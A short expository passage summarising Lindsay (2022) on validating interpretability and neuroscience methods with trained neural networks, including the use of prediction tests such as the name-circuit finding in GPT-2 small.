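Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, sees another problem with tests whose answers are known. Researchers who know the answer can let it guide their analysis without noticing, then credit the method with finding it. Tests built from tidy programs also favour methods that find tidy programs, while trained networks may use algorithms that nobody has thought of. Lindsay considers trained networks more suitable than a microprocessor for testing the methods of neuroscience, partly because their units resemble neurons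 and partly because nobody knows in advance how they work.

For systems whose workings are unknown, Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether its explanation correctly predicts the result of a new experiment. For example, the explanation of the circuit for names in GPT-2 small correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would make the model choose the wrong name more often.
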